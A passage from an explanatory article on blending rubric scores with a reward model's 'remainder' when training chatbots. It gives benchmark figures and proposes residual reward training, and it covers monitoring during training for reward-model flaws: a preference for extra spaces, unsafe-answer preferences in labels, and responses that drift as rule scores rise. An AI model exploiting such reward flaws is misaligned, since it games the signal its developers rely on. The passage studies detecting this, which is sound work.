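| Rules alone | 67.4 | The score on each criterion | Effects on anything the list omits |
| Reward model alone | 77.1 | One total score | Which qualities earn it |
| Rules plus the full reward model | 78.1 | The score on each criterion and the reward model's total | How much the two overlap |
| Rules plus the remainder | 79.6 | The score on each criterion and the size of the remainder | Which qualities the remainder rewards |

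The reward model alone beat the rules alone by almost ten points, so in this test the rules left out a lot that mattered. The rules still added 2.5 points when combined with the remainder. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only on chat, with one small chatbot, and its 1.5-point advantage over simple addition could be partly due to chance.

The study also found that a chatbot can neglect criteria that are on the list. As the total rubric score rose, the score on conciseness criteria fell because other criteria had much more weight. Putting the scores on a common scale and then giving each heading equal influence raised the rules-only result from 67.4 to 72.5. Developers can detect such neglect from the scores for each criterion, but not from the total alone.

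The remainder can contain flaws as well as good judgements. Xia and colleagues' reward model comes from the Skywork series, as does the one that favoured extra spaces between words. A rubric wouldn't explain that preference, so it would stay in the remainder. Dividing the remainder by its standard deviation can also amplify flaws. If the rules explained 96% of the variance in the reward model's scores, this step would multiply the remainder by five.

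A developer can instead learn the remainder directly from preference pairs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) does this for robots, by assuming that the true reward is a known reward plus a learned correction. For a chatbot, let g be the score from the rules and ρ the output of a neural network. Training would keep g fixed and adjust ρ to minimise

loss = −log σ( [g(x, y_c) + ρ(x, y_c)] − [g(x, y_r) + ρ(x, y_r)] ),

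where y_c and y_r are again the chosen and rejected responses. A penalty on large values of ρ would make the network leave as much as possible to the rules. But ρ would learn whatever the labels contain, including the preference for unsafe answers that relabelling up to 1,000 LMArena votes reduced.

Another option is to use the rules only when they seem to help. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained a judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading, and to ignore it if misleading. They had found that, on 300 difficult pairs, poor rubrics lowered one judge's accuracy from 61.0% to 49.3%, and good ones raised it to 74.7%. A developer can see how often the trained judge ignored the rubric, but not what it relied on instead.

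### Watching the residual during training

Keeping the rules and the remainder separate lets a developer monitor each one. If the rule score keeps rising while the remainder falls, the chatbot's responses may be losing qualities that the list omits. The developer could then read the responses with the lowest remainders to look for a new rule. This only works for qualities that the reward model's score reflects, and that score may become less reliable as the responses move away from the model's training data.

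Fresh human labels are a better check. Every few hundred steps, a developer could sample pairs of responses from the current chatbot, ask people to choose the better one in each pair, and recalculate the label residual. With 300 pairs, the standard error would be under three percentage points, so a large rise would be detectable. In the toy example, the residual would climb from zero towards 100% as coverage passed 7.1, even as the rule score kept improving.
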